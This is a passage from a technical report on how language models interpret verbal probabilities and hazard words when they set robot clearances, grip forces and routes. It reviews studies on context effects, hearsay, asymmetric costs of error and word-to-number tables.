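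The researchers then used 60 statements with known answers, half of them true and half false, such as "the nearest planet to the sun is Mercury" and "the nearest planet to the sun is Mars". A separate check confirmed that four models could usually tell which were true. If Maria says a statement is likely, whether it is true shouldn't affect how confident we take her to be. A new group of 89 people answered the same kind of question, and the average human score fell by 0.9 points, compared with an average fall of 4.3 points for the models.

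The six models that agreed best with people gave numbers 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false than when it was true, a much larger difference than people showed. The gap was 49.5 points for "possible" and about 5.7 for "uncertain". If the 7.0 and the 49.5 cover the same six models, "possible" alone contributes about 3.5 points, or half of the average gap, because the average is taken over 14 terms.

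The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Belém and colleagues repeated the test with 400 statements from school science questions and found gaps of 5.9 to 17.3 points in nine of the ten models. They describe these gaps as smaller than the original ones, but that is hard to reconcile with the original average of 7.0 points. At temperature 1, the gaps on the trivia statements were 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5).

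In the hospital example with a patient at risk, a shift of 7 percentage points from any starting chance of 20% or more would change the best clearance by at most 0.1 m. But if a model read "possible" as 10% instead of 60%, the best clearance would fall from 0.9 m to 0.6 m.

The effect can also appear in what a model writes. Belém and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines about two invented studies. Scientists in one considered it "probable" that human activity drives climate change, and scientists in the other considered it "probable" that early vaccination raises the chance of autism. ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" the first claim, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" for the second. The weaker headline misstates how confident the scientists were, although many readers would prefer it for a false medical claim. A model could water down a nurse's unusual but correct warning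 in the same way.

### What newer models show

A few searches of arXiv in early December 2026 found no direct repeat of this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Petridis and colleagues tested newer models but deliberately left out the speaker and the statement, so their results can't show whether the belief effect has shrunk. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) found a related failure. GPT-4's accuracy on questions about people's beliefs fell from 93.4% to 22.0% when the beliefs were false, because it tended to reject the belief instead of acknowledging that the person held it.

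Jhang's experiment comes closest among recent work, though it asks for the model's own estimate. The model reads a short description of a scene and estimates how likely a statement about it is. In a separate call, it also reads one new fact that people had labelled as making the statement more or less likely. The fact begins with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

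In all 15 set-ups, the estimates moved in the labelled direction, by 16.1 to 28.9 points on average. In 13 of them, "someone said" reduced the movement, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. This is probably justified, since hearsay deserves less weight than an established fact, but Jhang had no human standard for how much less. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the phrase did more than reduce the movement, as the share of estimates that moved the wrong way also rose from 9.2% to 11.7%.

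The size of the discount depended on the direction of the news. The table shows the average movement in points.

| Model | Raises the estimate: learned | Raises it: someone said | Lowers the estimate: learned | Lowers it: someone said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.9 | 23.3 | 24.7 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 27.9 | 24.9 | 28.7 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 25.4 | 24.0 | 18.6 | 13.9 |
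| OLMo-2-7B | 14.4 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 25.7 |

GPT-6.1 Sol discounted hearsay by a tenth when the hearsay raised its estimate and by a third when the hearsay lowered it. If this carries over to robots, the wording of the question could determine the direction of the error. A model asked how likely a collision is would discount second-hand reassurance more than second-hand warnings, which is cautious, but it would discount the warnings more if asked how likely a safe passage is. Jhang noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs its own test.

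The answer format also affected how far the estimates moved between contexts. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the average movement fell by 43% in Qwen3-8B and by about 10% in GPT-6.1 Sol. Testers who compare contexts should therefore keep the answer format fixed.

### Splitting the variation

Testing every word in every context shows how much of the variation comes from each. Suppose the robot has room for any clearance it chooses, and a model gives these invented answers in metres:

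| | "Quiet" | "Crowded" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Patients | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Changing "quiet" to "crowded" adds 0.40 m to the safety margin with staff but nothing with patients, so the average word effect of 0.20 m is wrong for both groups.

Each clearance is the sum of the overall average, a word effect, a context effect and an interaction, which is whatever the first three leave unexplained:

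- **Word:** "quiet" is 0.10 m below the overall average of 0.75 m and "crowded" is 0.10 m above it.
- **Context:** staff are 0.15 m below the overall average and patients 0.15 m above it.
- **Interaction:** for "quiet" with staff, the first three parts predict 0.75 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.50 m. The model gave 0.40 m, so the interaction is −0.10 m. It is 0.10 m in size in the other three cells too.

Squaring each effect and adding over the four cells gives 4 × 0.10² = 0.04 for the word, 4 × 0.15² = 0.09 for the context and 0.04 for the interaction. The total is 0.17, so the word accounts for 24% of the variation, the context for 53% and the interaction for 24% (rounded). In a two-by-two table, the word and interaction shares are always equal when the word has no effect in one context.

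Patients may well need more room than staff, so a large context share isn't necessarily a fault. The share also depends on which contexts the tester includes, just as it depended on the starting values in Tabach's experiment. The missing word effect could mean that the model reached a maximum of 0.90 m, or that it responds to "patients" and ignores everything else. Testers can raise the maximum to see whether the word effect returns.

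If a context is irrelevant, both the context and interaction shares should be close to zero. Suppose a calm message yields 0.40 m for "quiet" and 0.80 m for "crowded", while an anxious one yields 0.50 m and 0.70 m. Both tones average 0.60 m, so the context share is zero. But the anxious tone halves the effect of the word, and the interaction accounts for 10% of the variation, which a tester would miss by comparing only the averages.

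Interactions are harder to measure than averages because they combine the errors of four cells. If each cell's average has an independent standard error of 0.03 m, the difference between the two word effects has a standard error of 0.06 m. The difference here is 0.20 m, which is large enough to detect, but a difference of 0.05 m would not be.

### Severity, tone, speaker and language

The most direct test of severity and tone used medical questions. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet what ten verbal probabilities meant, varying how serious the condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious. When the models had to give a number, it changed significantly with severity or tone in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word, where about two would be expected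 by chance. The paper doesn't report the size or direction of the changes, so a robot's designer can't tell whether an anxious message would produce more caution or less.

Without that requirement, the models often gave no number, from 31% of the time for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 94% for ChatGPT-4o. Severity multiplied the odds of a missing number by 3.25, and anxious wording by 4.63. A model that omitted the number half the time for a calm patient would omit it about 82% of the time for an anxious one. A robot that keeps its old settings when it receives no number would therefore be less likely to adjust them for a worried nurse.

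Stronger models may be less affected by context, at least when they receive exact figures. In the number-to-word test by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, the setting, which ranged from floods to restaurants, affected most models' scores but had little effect on GPT-5.4's. High stakes didn't consistently raise or lower the scores. Giving the models the key figures directly, instead of having them work the figures out from a list, also reduced the variation between settings.

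*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found a stronger effect when prompts steered models toward fear. The models often became extremely risk-averse in gambles, and in some settings Qwen3-8B almost never gambled. These were small open models, and the prompts were meant to change the model's own state. A nurse who sounds frightened might have much less effect.

The meaning of a risk word can depend on who uses it. European guidelines for drug labels use "common" for side effects that occur in 1% to 10% of people. Ordinary readers put the word at 58.7% on average, according to a review by Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*. A model should therefore give "common" a much lower number when it comes from a drug leaflet than from a patient. The four models that Jackson and colleagues tested gave averages from 16.5% to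 65.5%, all above the guideline's 10% upper limit.

The phrasing of a claim can affect whether a model accepts it, even when the phrasing reveals little about what the speaker knows. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and checked whether 18 open models, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, accepted them. Formal language, appeals to authority, commands such as "Remember that…" and the tone people use with children were especially persuasive. "My brother believes…" was among the least persuasive forms. Larger models accepted false claims less often. The study measured whether models accepted claims, not what numbers they produced, but it suggests that "Remember that the corridor is crowded" could have more effect on a robot than "My colleague believes the corridor is crowded". Some of that difference would be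 justified because the second message is hearsay, but a command or a formal tone doesn't change how crowded the corridor is.

The evidence on prompt language is older. Tang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's median for "we doubt" differed by 65 points between English and Chinese prompts, an even larger gap than GPT-4's. "Very good chance" differed by 15 points in GPT-3.5 and 10 in GPT-4, so the effect isn't limited to "we doubt". Whether the sentence was about a man or a woman made no significant difference in either model.

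Some languages also mark the source of information in their grammar. Turkish has one past-tense ending for events the speaker has direct evidence of and another for events known indirectly, such as from a report. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) varied how trustworthy the source was. According to Jhang's summary, people's responses to trustworthiness were stable, while the models' were unstable and often went in the wrong direction. A hospital that tests its robot only in English would miss this kind of error.

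### When people shift too

One defense of these models is that people also read the same word differently for common and rare events, and for mild and serious ones. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and interpret "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) lists the human value for "possible" as about 37% in the benchmark that Petridis and colleagues used and 60% in Belém and colleagues' data. A model trained on human writing would be unlikely to give one fixed number for such a word.

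This reply works when the task is to understand the speaker. If nurses use "possible" for smaller chances when they talk about rare events, a model that does the same interprets their words more accurately than one that assigns each word a fixed number. But the model's shift has to match people's in size as well as direction. Belém and colleagues gave people and models the same task, and the models' shift was much larger, so human usage can justify only a small part of it.

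The reply is weaker when the number sets a safety margin. A nurse who misjudges a warning can look down the corridor and correct the mistake, and another nurse may judge the same warning differently. But a bias in a model affects every robot that runs the model.

Tone is the hardest case, because a nurse may sound anxious for a good reason. A hospital could check this by comparing how often near misses follow anxious and calm messages that use the same risk word. If they are more common after anxious messages, tone should count as a relevant fact. The language of the message should not, since describing a corridor in Chinese doesn't change how dangerous it is.

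## Checking the margin against what the situation needs

A model can agree with people about every risk word and still leave a robot too little room, because the people who supply the numbers may not know how quickly the robot can stop. In the ladder from the first section, people's 0.40 m for "busy" was shorter than the robot's stopping distance of 0.52 m, which assumed that the person ahead stood still. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) uses an industrial standard's limit of 1.6 m/s as the fastest that any part of a person's body approaches a robot. At that speed, a person could cover 1.68 m in the 1.05 s that the hospital robot needs to react and stop from 0.8 m/s. With its own stopping distance of 0.52 m added, the robot would need 2.20 m, more than twice people's median of 0.90 m for "packed".

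The risk word doesn't affect this worst-case distance, because the robot needs 2.20 m whether a step toward it is likely or unlikely. A busy hospital rarely has that much room to spare. If the designer accepts a small risk of contact, the margin can be shorter, but it then depends on the risk word.

### From a tolerated risk to a distance

Consider the clearance m at the robot's side as it passes someone. Contact happens if the person steps toward the robot, which has a chance p, and comes further than m. Let F(m) be the chance that a person who steps out comes no further than m. Then

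chance of contact = p × (1 − F(m)).

Setting this equal to the risk d that the designer tolerates and solving for m gives

m = F⁻¹(1 − d/p),

where F⁻¹ turns a share of steps into the distance that covers that share. If p is no larger than d, the robot needs no margin for this hazard. *HMPCC* (2025), which describes a controller for robots that move among people, uses the same kind of limit. It keeps the probability of coming within a set distance of a person below a chosen risk level.

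The word "unlikely" provides p and the situation provides F, but someone has to choose d. If d is 0.001, the robot may touch someone once in a thousand passes. Suppose the reach of a step is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 m and a standard deviation of 0.2 m. If "unlikely" means 10%, d/p is 0.01, so the margin has to cover 99% of steps, which takes 0.5 + 2.33 × 0.2 ≈ 0.97 m. If it means 20%, the margin has to cover 99.5% of steps, which takes about 1.02 m, only 5 cm more.

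Other hazards have a heavy tail, so extreme distances are rare but not negligible. A loose trolley usually stops within a metre but occasionally rolls down the whole corridor, and if the corridor is narrow, the robot can't get out of its way. If the chance that the trolley rolls further than m is (0.5/m)², the margin is 0.5 × √(p/d).

| Reading of "unlikely" | Margin with normal reach (m) | Margin with heavy tail (m) |
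|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 1.02 | 7.1 |
| 30% | 1.04 | 8.7 |

The first and last rows are the limits of the middle 80% of readings in Kucharski's quiz. Across that range the margin changes by 13 cm for the person and by more than 5 m for the trolley, so the harm done by misreading a word depends on the hazard. If the nurse means 20% and the model reads 10%, the chance of contact doubles to 0.2% in both cases, but guarding against this error would take an extra 5 cm for the person and 2.1 m for the trolley. A tester who allows every model an error of 10 percentage points is therefore too strict about one hazard or too lenient about the other.

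Misjudging the hazard can be worse than misreading the word. If the people in the corridor are unsteady patients whose steps have a standard deviation of 0.3 m instead of 0.2 m, a clearance of 0.97 m gives a 0.6% chance of contact, six times the tolerated risk. If the hazard is the trolley instead, the same clearance gives a 2.7% chance. *HMPCC* represents people's future positions with normal distributions, for which a misread word matters least.

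### When the two errors have different costs

A tolerated risk of one in a thousand may look arbitrary, but it can come from comparing costs. Let c_u be the cost of each metre by which the margin falls short, and c_o the cost of each metre that turns out to be unnecessary. A little extra margin is wasted whenever the existing margin was already enough, and useful whenever it wasn't. If Q is the share of passes in which the margin is enough, adding more is worthwhile until

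c_o × Q = c_u × (1 − Q), which gives Q = c_u/(c_u + c_o).

The best margin is therefore a quantile, the distance that is enough in a share Q of all passes, including those in which nobody steps out. The rule comes from a classic stock problem, in which a newspaper seller must order copies before knowing how many people will want one. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) calls Q the critical ratio.

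The two formulas agree when d equals 1 − Q. A designer who tolerates a contact risk of 0.001 therefore treats a missing metre of margin as 999 times as bad as an unnecessary one. If the ratio were 99 to 1, d would be 0.01, and the margin for the person at p = 10% would fall from 0.97 m to 0.76 m. That change is four times as large as the change from misreading "unlikely".

The cost formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to the shortfall. But a fall may be just as bad when the clearance is 1 cm too short as when it is 20 cm too short. The designer then has to compare the costs step by step, as in the hospital example with the patient at risk.

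Language models have had trouble with the newspaper seller's problem. People tend to order too little when running out is expensive and too much when leftovers are expensive, so their orders lie too close to average demand. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) found the same pattern in GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small LLaMA-8B. GPT-4 deviated by up to 70% more than people did, while GPT-4o came close to the best order. The bias persisted even when the researchers supplied the formula, and they attribute this to the models' architecture. But GPT-4o's good results suggest that the bias is not a limit on language models in general. Of the five models that Zhao and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1 and a Gemini 2.5 model largely overcame it. Stronger models have come out since both studies.

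The same habit would be dangerous in a robot. Zhao and colleagues describe the bias as starting from the average and moving only part of the way to the best answer. If a model starts from the average step of 0.5 m and moves halfway to the best answer of 0.97 m, it chooses about 0.73 m. About 12% of steps go further than that, so the chance of contact is 1.2%, or 12 times the tolerated risk. Most people would find 0.73 m sensible because it is well above the average step.

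### Why average error is a poor score

Average error counts a margin that is a metre too small the same as one that is a metre too large. In an invented example, two models each make ten passes, with a penalty of 99 units for each missing metre and 1 unit for each unnecessary metre. The first model always leaves 0.1 m too much. The second is exactly right nine times and 0.5 m short once. The second has half the average error (0.05 m against 0.1 m), but its total penalty is 49.5 units against the first model's 1.

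| | Average error (m) | Average cost per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 m too much | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Exact nine times, 0.5 m short once | 0.05 | 4.95 |

The second model has half the average error and almost 50 times the cost.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that an uninformed forecast can have a lower average error than an informed one. In a simulation with 100,000 forecasts of a volatile price, a statistician who knew how the prices were generated predicted the expected price each day, while a pessimist predicted 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 compared with 0.97, because the price was usually near zero and only occasionally jumped. Predicting the median minimizes the expected absolute error, and the median doesn't depend on how large those jumps are. Similarly, most people in a corridor barely move and a few step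 far out, so a model could have a low average error while leaving almost no room for them.

Testers can fix this by choosing a score that suits the decision. For a margin that should be enough in a share Q of cases, they can multiply each shortfall by Q and each excess by 1 − Q. Gneiting shows that a score of this form rewards reporting the quantile rather than the average. In the example above, with Q at 0.99, the second model again scores about 50 times worse. Testers also have to tell the model which quantity they want, because "What is a good clearance?" could mean the average clearance needed or the clearance that is enough 99% of the time.

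According to *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026), researchers evaluate most failure-prediction systems for robots using measures that don't account for differences in consequences.

Even the average loss can hide a rare disaster if most runs go very well. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about harmful text, where many safe answers can offset a few terrible ones, and focuses instead on the average of the worst cases. In the example above, the average loss over the worst tenth of passes is 0.1 units for the first model and 49.5 for the second.

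### Grip force, where testers can measure the need

Clearances are hard to check against what the situation needs. Amani and colleagues' robot kept further from obstacles in a "very busy" work zone than in a "very empty" one, but nobody established how much distance either zone required. Grip force is easier to check because testers can find the smallest force that lifts an object and see whether a larger one damages it. Two studies have compared the forces models produced with such a standard, but neither gave its model the word "fragile".

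In *DeliGrasp* (2024), GPT-4 received the verb "pick" and a short object name such as "raspberry", "empty paper cup" or "bag of rice". It estimated the object's mass, friction and stiffness, and calculated the force from the mass and friction. The gripper then closed until it measured that force. The 12 objects weighed between 0.8 g and 900 g, and the robot tried to pick up each one ten times.

The robot lifted the object without damage in 80% of the trials. The best conventional method, which adjusted the grip when it measured slipping, succeeded in 55%. Three of the 120 grasps damaged the object: a raspberry, a taco shell and a piece of dried tofu skin. The other 21 failures were slips, ten of them with the bag of rice. The researchers estimated that the rice needed 26.5 N and the gripper could apply at most 16 N, so a better number would hardly have helped with the rice.

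The researchers report that GPT-4 overestimated the required force by a factor of 1.95 on average. This seems at odds with 21 of its 24 failures being slips, but the average combines overestimates and underestimates.

| Object | Estimated need (N) | GPT-4's force (N) | Successful grasps out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper aeroplane | 0.02 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Empty paper cup | 0.11 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Paper cup filled with water | 3.12 | 4.08 | 10 |
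| Tail of a stuffed animal | 2.18 | 0.61 | 7 |
| Avocado | 6.00 | 3.92 | 9 |

The force for the paper aeroplane was five times too high, but the excess was only 0.08 N, while the force for the stuffed animal was 1.57 N too low. The minimum forces used for comparison are also imprecise, because the researchers calculated them from each object's mass and assumed the same friction for every object. The avocado rarely slipped at two-thirds of its calculated minimum, so its true minimum was probably lower.

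GPT-4 responded well to some changes in wording. Describing a cup as "filled with water" instead of "empty" raised the force 16-fold, and the robot lifted both cups every time. Changing the verb from "pick" to "check" lowered the force for the avocado from 3.92 N to 0.5 N, which makes sense for testing ripeness. But calling the avocado "larger" did not change GPT-4's estimate of its mass, which stayed at 200 g. The larger avocado weighed about 307 g, and eight of ten grasps failed. When the prompt told GPT-4 to first compare the avocado with lighter and heavier objects, the estimate rose to 250 g and eight of ten grasps succeeded.

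*Exp-Force*, from 2026, used a better standard and newer models. For most of its 129 objects, a gripper started at 0.25 N and tightened slightly each time the object slipped, and the final force was taken as the minimum needed. The models saw a photograph of the object and information about the gripper, but no name and no risk word from a person. A word such as "fragile" could come only from a model's description of the photograph.

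Without examples, the models recognised most objects but guessed their friction and then applied a formula for rigid bodies. For an opened box of crackers weighing 236 g, this gave 5.5 N, which was 2.75 times the need and crushed the box. Beveridge and Nayar explain why such formulas fail for soft materials. A soft object or fingertip flattens under pressure, and the larger contact area adds grip:

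μF + τA = mg.

Here F is the total force, μ the friction coefficient, A the contact area and τ the extra grip per unit of area. If μ is 0.5, an object weighing 1 N needs 2 N when the second term is negligible, but only 1.2 N when the contact area carries 0.4 N of the weight. A soft peach therefore needs less force than a hard one of the same weight, and it also bruises more easily.

In *Exp-Force*, giving language models past examples of similar objects with their measured forces cut the average error to around half a newton. Conventional image models trained on the same measurements reached about 0.50 N, so much of the gain probably came from the measurements rather than the language models' general knowledge.

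*Exp-Force* then used Gemini-3-Flash in a test on a real robot, which grasped 30 new objects five times each. The paper counted a grip as excessive if it held the object with more than three times the minimum force or exceeded that minimum by more than 4 N, so an excessive grip didn't always cause damage.

| Objects and prompt | Appropriate | Excessive | Too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without examples | 63% | 34% | 3% |
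| All, with seven examples | 87% | 1% | 11% |
| Fragile and heavy, without examples | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Fragile and heavy, with seven examples | 84% | 0% | 16% |

The examples reduced the average error from 4.0 N to 0.59 N but made weak grips almost four times as common. They removed about 33 excessive grips per hundred and added about 8 weak ones. The model therefore did better without the examples if a drop is more than about four times as bad as an excessive grip, as it might be with a full champagne glass over a stone floor.

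Sensors can make it less harmful to start with too weak a grip. When the researchers switched on a program that detects slipping and tightens the grip, it rescued every grasp that had started too weak. *FORTE* (2025), which introduced the same sensing fingers, reports 91.9% success over 310 trials that started at 0.25 N and tightened when the object slipped, compared with 52.6% without slip detection. Starting with such a low force would be a mistake without slip detection. A gripper that can correct a weak grip should start low, though, because it can tighten its hold later but can't repair a cracked egg.

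You can't tell from a photograph whether an opaque bottle is full, or from the word "avocado" whether the fruit is ripe. Beveridge and Nayar measured 270 fruits and vegetables of 52 kinds and found that their properties varied within each kind. Their robot used the kind only for a first guess, then refined it by touch, which cut the excess force by more than half compared with grips that didn't adapt.

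In more recent work, the model writes the control program itself. In *FORCA* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 programmed a robot to peel a cucumber that a person was holding. Without force readings, the blade pressed too hard 13.4% of the time and lost contact 40.6% of the time. With force readings, these figures fell to 2.7% and 2.2%. The readings reduced both errors, whereas changing a fixed force usually reduces one and increases the other.

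### Several mild warnings at once

Hazards that are minor separately can together make a safety margin too small. If a wet floor halves the hospital robot's braking rate, its stopping distance from 0.8 m/s rises from 0.52 m to 0.84 m. If dim light alone doubles its reaction time, the distance rises to 0.72 m. A clearance of 0.90 m is enough in either case, but when the floor is wet and the light is dim, the robot needs 1.04 m. A model that checks "slightly wet" and "a bit dark" separately would accept the 0.90 m clearance even though it is too short.

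*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested for this failure with sensor readings instead of risk words. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek, Kimi and Llama 3.1 8B assessed 60 invented scenarios at temperature zero. When one reading exceeded its limit, even by 1%, the models almost always detected this, with scores between 0.975 and 1.000.

In 20 other scenarios, several readings were high but none exceeded its limit. One had carbon monoxide at 56 ppm with a limit of 70, carbon dioxide at 1,640 ppm with a limit of 2,000, and fine dust and chemical vapours at about 80% of their limits. The models typically listed each reading as safe and concluded that the room was safe. Workplace safety rules use a combined index, which divides each reading by its limit and adds the results. For this room, the index is 0.80 + 0.82 + 0.80 + 0.81 = 3.23,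 and anything above 1 is a reason for concern.

The index may overstate the danger, because it is meant for substances with similar effects on the body. Four unrelated readings at 26% of their limits would also put it above 1, and an alarm set to go off at that point would sound most of the time. But four readings at 80% of their limits would give most safety officers a reason to increase ventilation.

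The scores also need careful interpretation. The models scored between 0.000 and 0.208 in these scenarios for recognising that precautions were necessary. But they scored no higher than 0.242 even when a reading exceeded its limit, because the marking rule required both a verdict and a justification. The automatic marking also gave low scores for comparing each reading with its limit, although Iqbal describes the models as listing the readings correctly.

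The scores for recommended actions give a clearer comparison. Gemini's score fell from 0.769 with one excessive reading to 0.167 with several high ones. DeepSeek's fell only from 0.764 to 0.592, so it still often recommended suitable precautions. The other three models scored poorly in both cases. Stronger models have come out since, and the study doesn't cover risk words. A tester could adapt it, though, by describing a corridor with one, two and then three mild warnings and checking whether the margin grows.

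### The cost of too much caution

Making every margin very large could avoid most of these problems, but the robot would do less of its job. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot learned to keep an extra distance from pillars. It had no collisions at the pillar size used in training, but its paths grew from 0.48 m to between 0.57 and 0.59 m, and it failed to reach the goal in 5.7% of attempts. Feng and colleagues warn that a robot can freeze if its camera system marks too large an area around an object.

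A robot 0.6 m wide has at most 0.9 m of clearance when it passes a person 0.5 m wide who is standing against the wall of a 2 m corridor, so the 0.97 m calculated above doesn't fit. The robot could wait, but it would then be in the way of beds and trolleys. It could also pass more slowly, which would give it a better chance of stopping in time if someone steps out. A model that can set only the clearance can't slow the robot down.

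Caution can also be spent in the wrong place. Endo, Honda and Yonetani (2026), in *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions*, built 1,350 route problems in a simulated supermarket, restaurant and hospital. Some instructions gave only the task, some added a word such as "safely", and some named what to avoid. The researchers had decided beforehand which hazards were worth a detour and which the robot must never cross, such as a worker on a ladder. The results for the hospital, with Claude Haiku 4.5 making the judgements in the last two rows, were:

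| Planner | Took a needless detour | Crossed a forbidden area |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 0% | 65% |
| Avoids every marked area equally | 66.7% | 25% |
| Model scores each area from 1 to 5 | 72% | 9.5% |
| Model compares areas with each other and with the detour | 48.7% | 0% |

Avoiding all marked areas equally was wasteful and still unsafe. When every route crosses a marked area, a planner that treats them all alike has no basis for choosing a route through a puddle over one past a worker on a ladder. Scoring each area separately had a similar weakness because the model's scores were mostly high and close together. A robot that responds to every risk word with a large margin would also have no basis for choosing which margin to give up when it can't keep them all.

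A more capable model didn't always reduce needless detours. Across all three buildings, the comparison method took them in 38.2% of the relevant problems with Haiku 4.5, 17.6% with Claude Sonnet 5 and 42.5% with Claude Opus 5. Opus 5's judgments of which of two areas was worse matched the researchers' most closely, but it also inferred hazards that weren't there. Given a description of a cleaning sign on a floor that was in fact dry, it inferred a film of water too thin to see and chose a detour twice as long.

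Much of the excess came from facts missing from the descriptions the model judged. Another model had written these from camera images, and they often mentioned the cleaning sign but not the dry tiles. When Endo and colleagues gave Haiku 4.5 their own complete descriptions, needless detours fell to 5.6%. A nurse who says "the floor has been cleaned but it's dry" could prevent a detour that "be careful, they've been cleaning" would cause.

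## Making the translation more dependable

No single remedy addresses all four tests, so engineers have to combine several. For example, a fixed table of meanings keeps the numbers stable but does not adjust them to the situation. A minimum margin prevents the most dangerous distances but does not improve how the model interprets the words.

### Fixed tables from word to number

US intelligence agencies use a table in which "very unlikely" means 5–20% and "likely" means 55–80%. In the IPCC's table, "very unlikely" means below 10%, "unlikely" below 33% and "likely" above 66%. A 15% chance is therefore "very unlikely" in an intelligence report but only "unlikely" in a climate report, so engineers have to specify which table applies.

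A table changes readers' interpretations only a little if they have to look it up. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports in one of four formats, and asked for their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers had in mind. They scored each answer by its overlap with the official range. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, that range shares 10 percentage points with the official 5–20%. The two ranges together span 19 points, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

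| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| No table | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the mouse is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people with a link opened the table. Among those who did, the overlap was still just 44%, probably because they opened it for only about two of the eight sentences.

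Studies of climate reports found the same pattern with weaker agreement. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested 223 people on 13 sentences. Printing the official range beside the word cut the share of best estimates outside that range from 53% to 41%, and the share of readers who put some phrases in the wrong order from 64% to 50%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found that printed ranges helped in all 25 samples, from 24 countries.

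Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the IPCC's table. Its ranges overlap, since every chance below 10% is also below 33%, and they are more extreme than ordinary usage. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, reports that the ranges Ho and colleagues built from people's own usage matched about 40% of readings, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. A good table therefore follows ordinary usage and gives each word a separate range with both ends stated.

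A model processes a table in its prompt with every request, whereas a person has to remember to open one. The model may still not follow the table, though the evidence on this is indirect. In *IDEA*, researchers told Qwen-3-32B to ignore one factor in a decision, and the instruction removed only 6% to 41% of that factor's influence, depending on how they asked for the answer. But Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out all ten of Tabach's exact-number instructions. Neither study used a table of risk words, so testers should measure how often a model's numbers fall within the table's ranges.

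It is safer to have the model choose only the word and let ordinary software look up the number in a table. The same word then always gets the same number, and the numerical order of the words can't reverse. But if the nurse, who hasn't read the table, says "unlikely" for a 30% chance and the table lists 10%, the robot will make the same mistake every time. A table of forces would also give a "fragile" egg and a "fragile" television the same grip. Tables therefore work better for probabilities than for margins, which the software can calculate from the probability and the situation.

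### A learned mapping

*IDEA* estimates the numbers from the model's own judgements instead of taking them from a table. It handles yes-or-no questions, such as whether to approve a loan, in four steps.

1. **Factors.** The language model lists facts that could affect the answer, such as whether the applicant has a stable job. Each is either true or false.
2. **Verbal judgements.** The model sees up to 256 combinations of these facts. For each, it says how likely the outcome is, using one of seven phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely".
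3. **Fitting.** The software estimates a number for each phrase, together with a formula that turns the facts into a probability.
4. **New cases.** The model decides which facts hold. If some are unknown, it fills them in 50 times with plausible values, and the software averages the formula's results.

The third step is circular because the formula needs numbers for the phrases, and those numbers depend on the formula. A method called expectation–maximisation solves this by alternating between estimating the numbers and refitting the formula. It starts with standard values, such as 75% for "likely". If the formula gives 60% for a combination that the model labelled "likely", the software assigns that combination a value about halfway between the two, 68%. It does the same for every other combination, then refits the formula to these values and resets "likely" to the average value of all the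 combinations with that label. It repeats the cycle until the numbers hardly change. Preset limits for each phrase keep "likely" above "unlikely".

With Qwen-3-32B, the method answered an average of 78.6% of questions correctly across five sets, compared with 71.8% when the researchers used a fixed table instead of the learned numbers. GPT-5.2, reasoning in writing without the method, reached 77.9%, though stronger models have come out since. Just over half of the gain over the fixed table came from one set, on predicting share prices, where accuracy rose from 51.6% to 69.3%. With two smaller Qwen models, the average gains were only 2.9 and 3.7 points.

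The method works only if the model's phrases follow the evidence. To check this, the researchers compared 7,680 pairs of combinations in which one had all the favourable facts of the other and at least one more. The models rated the stronger combination at least as likely in 87.6% of pairs, ranging from 80.8% for the smallest model on share prices to 94.2% for the largest on common-sense questions. The rest were wrongly ordered pairs, but the fitting can tolerate some errors. When the researchers replaced a tenth of Qwen-3-8B's phrases with neighbouring ones, accuracy fell by only about 1 point.

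A robot could use the same approach with facts such as "patients are present" and "the floor is wet". Engineers could then set the weight of an irrelevant fact, such as an anxious tone, to zero, which a prompt can't guarantee. Tone could still affect the safety margin indirectly if it changed which other facts the model marked as true.

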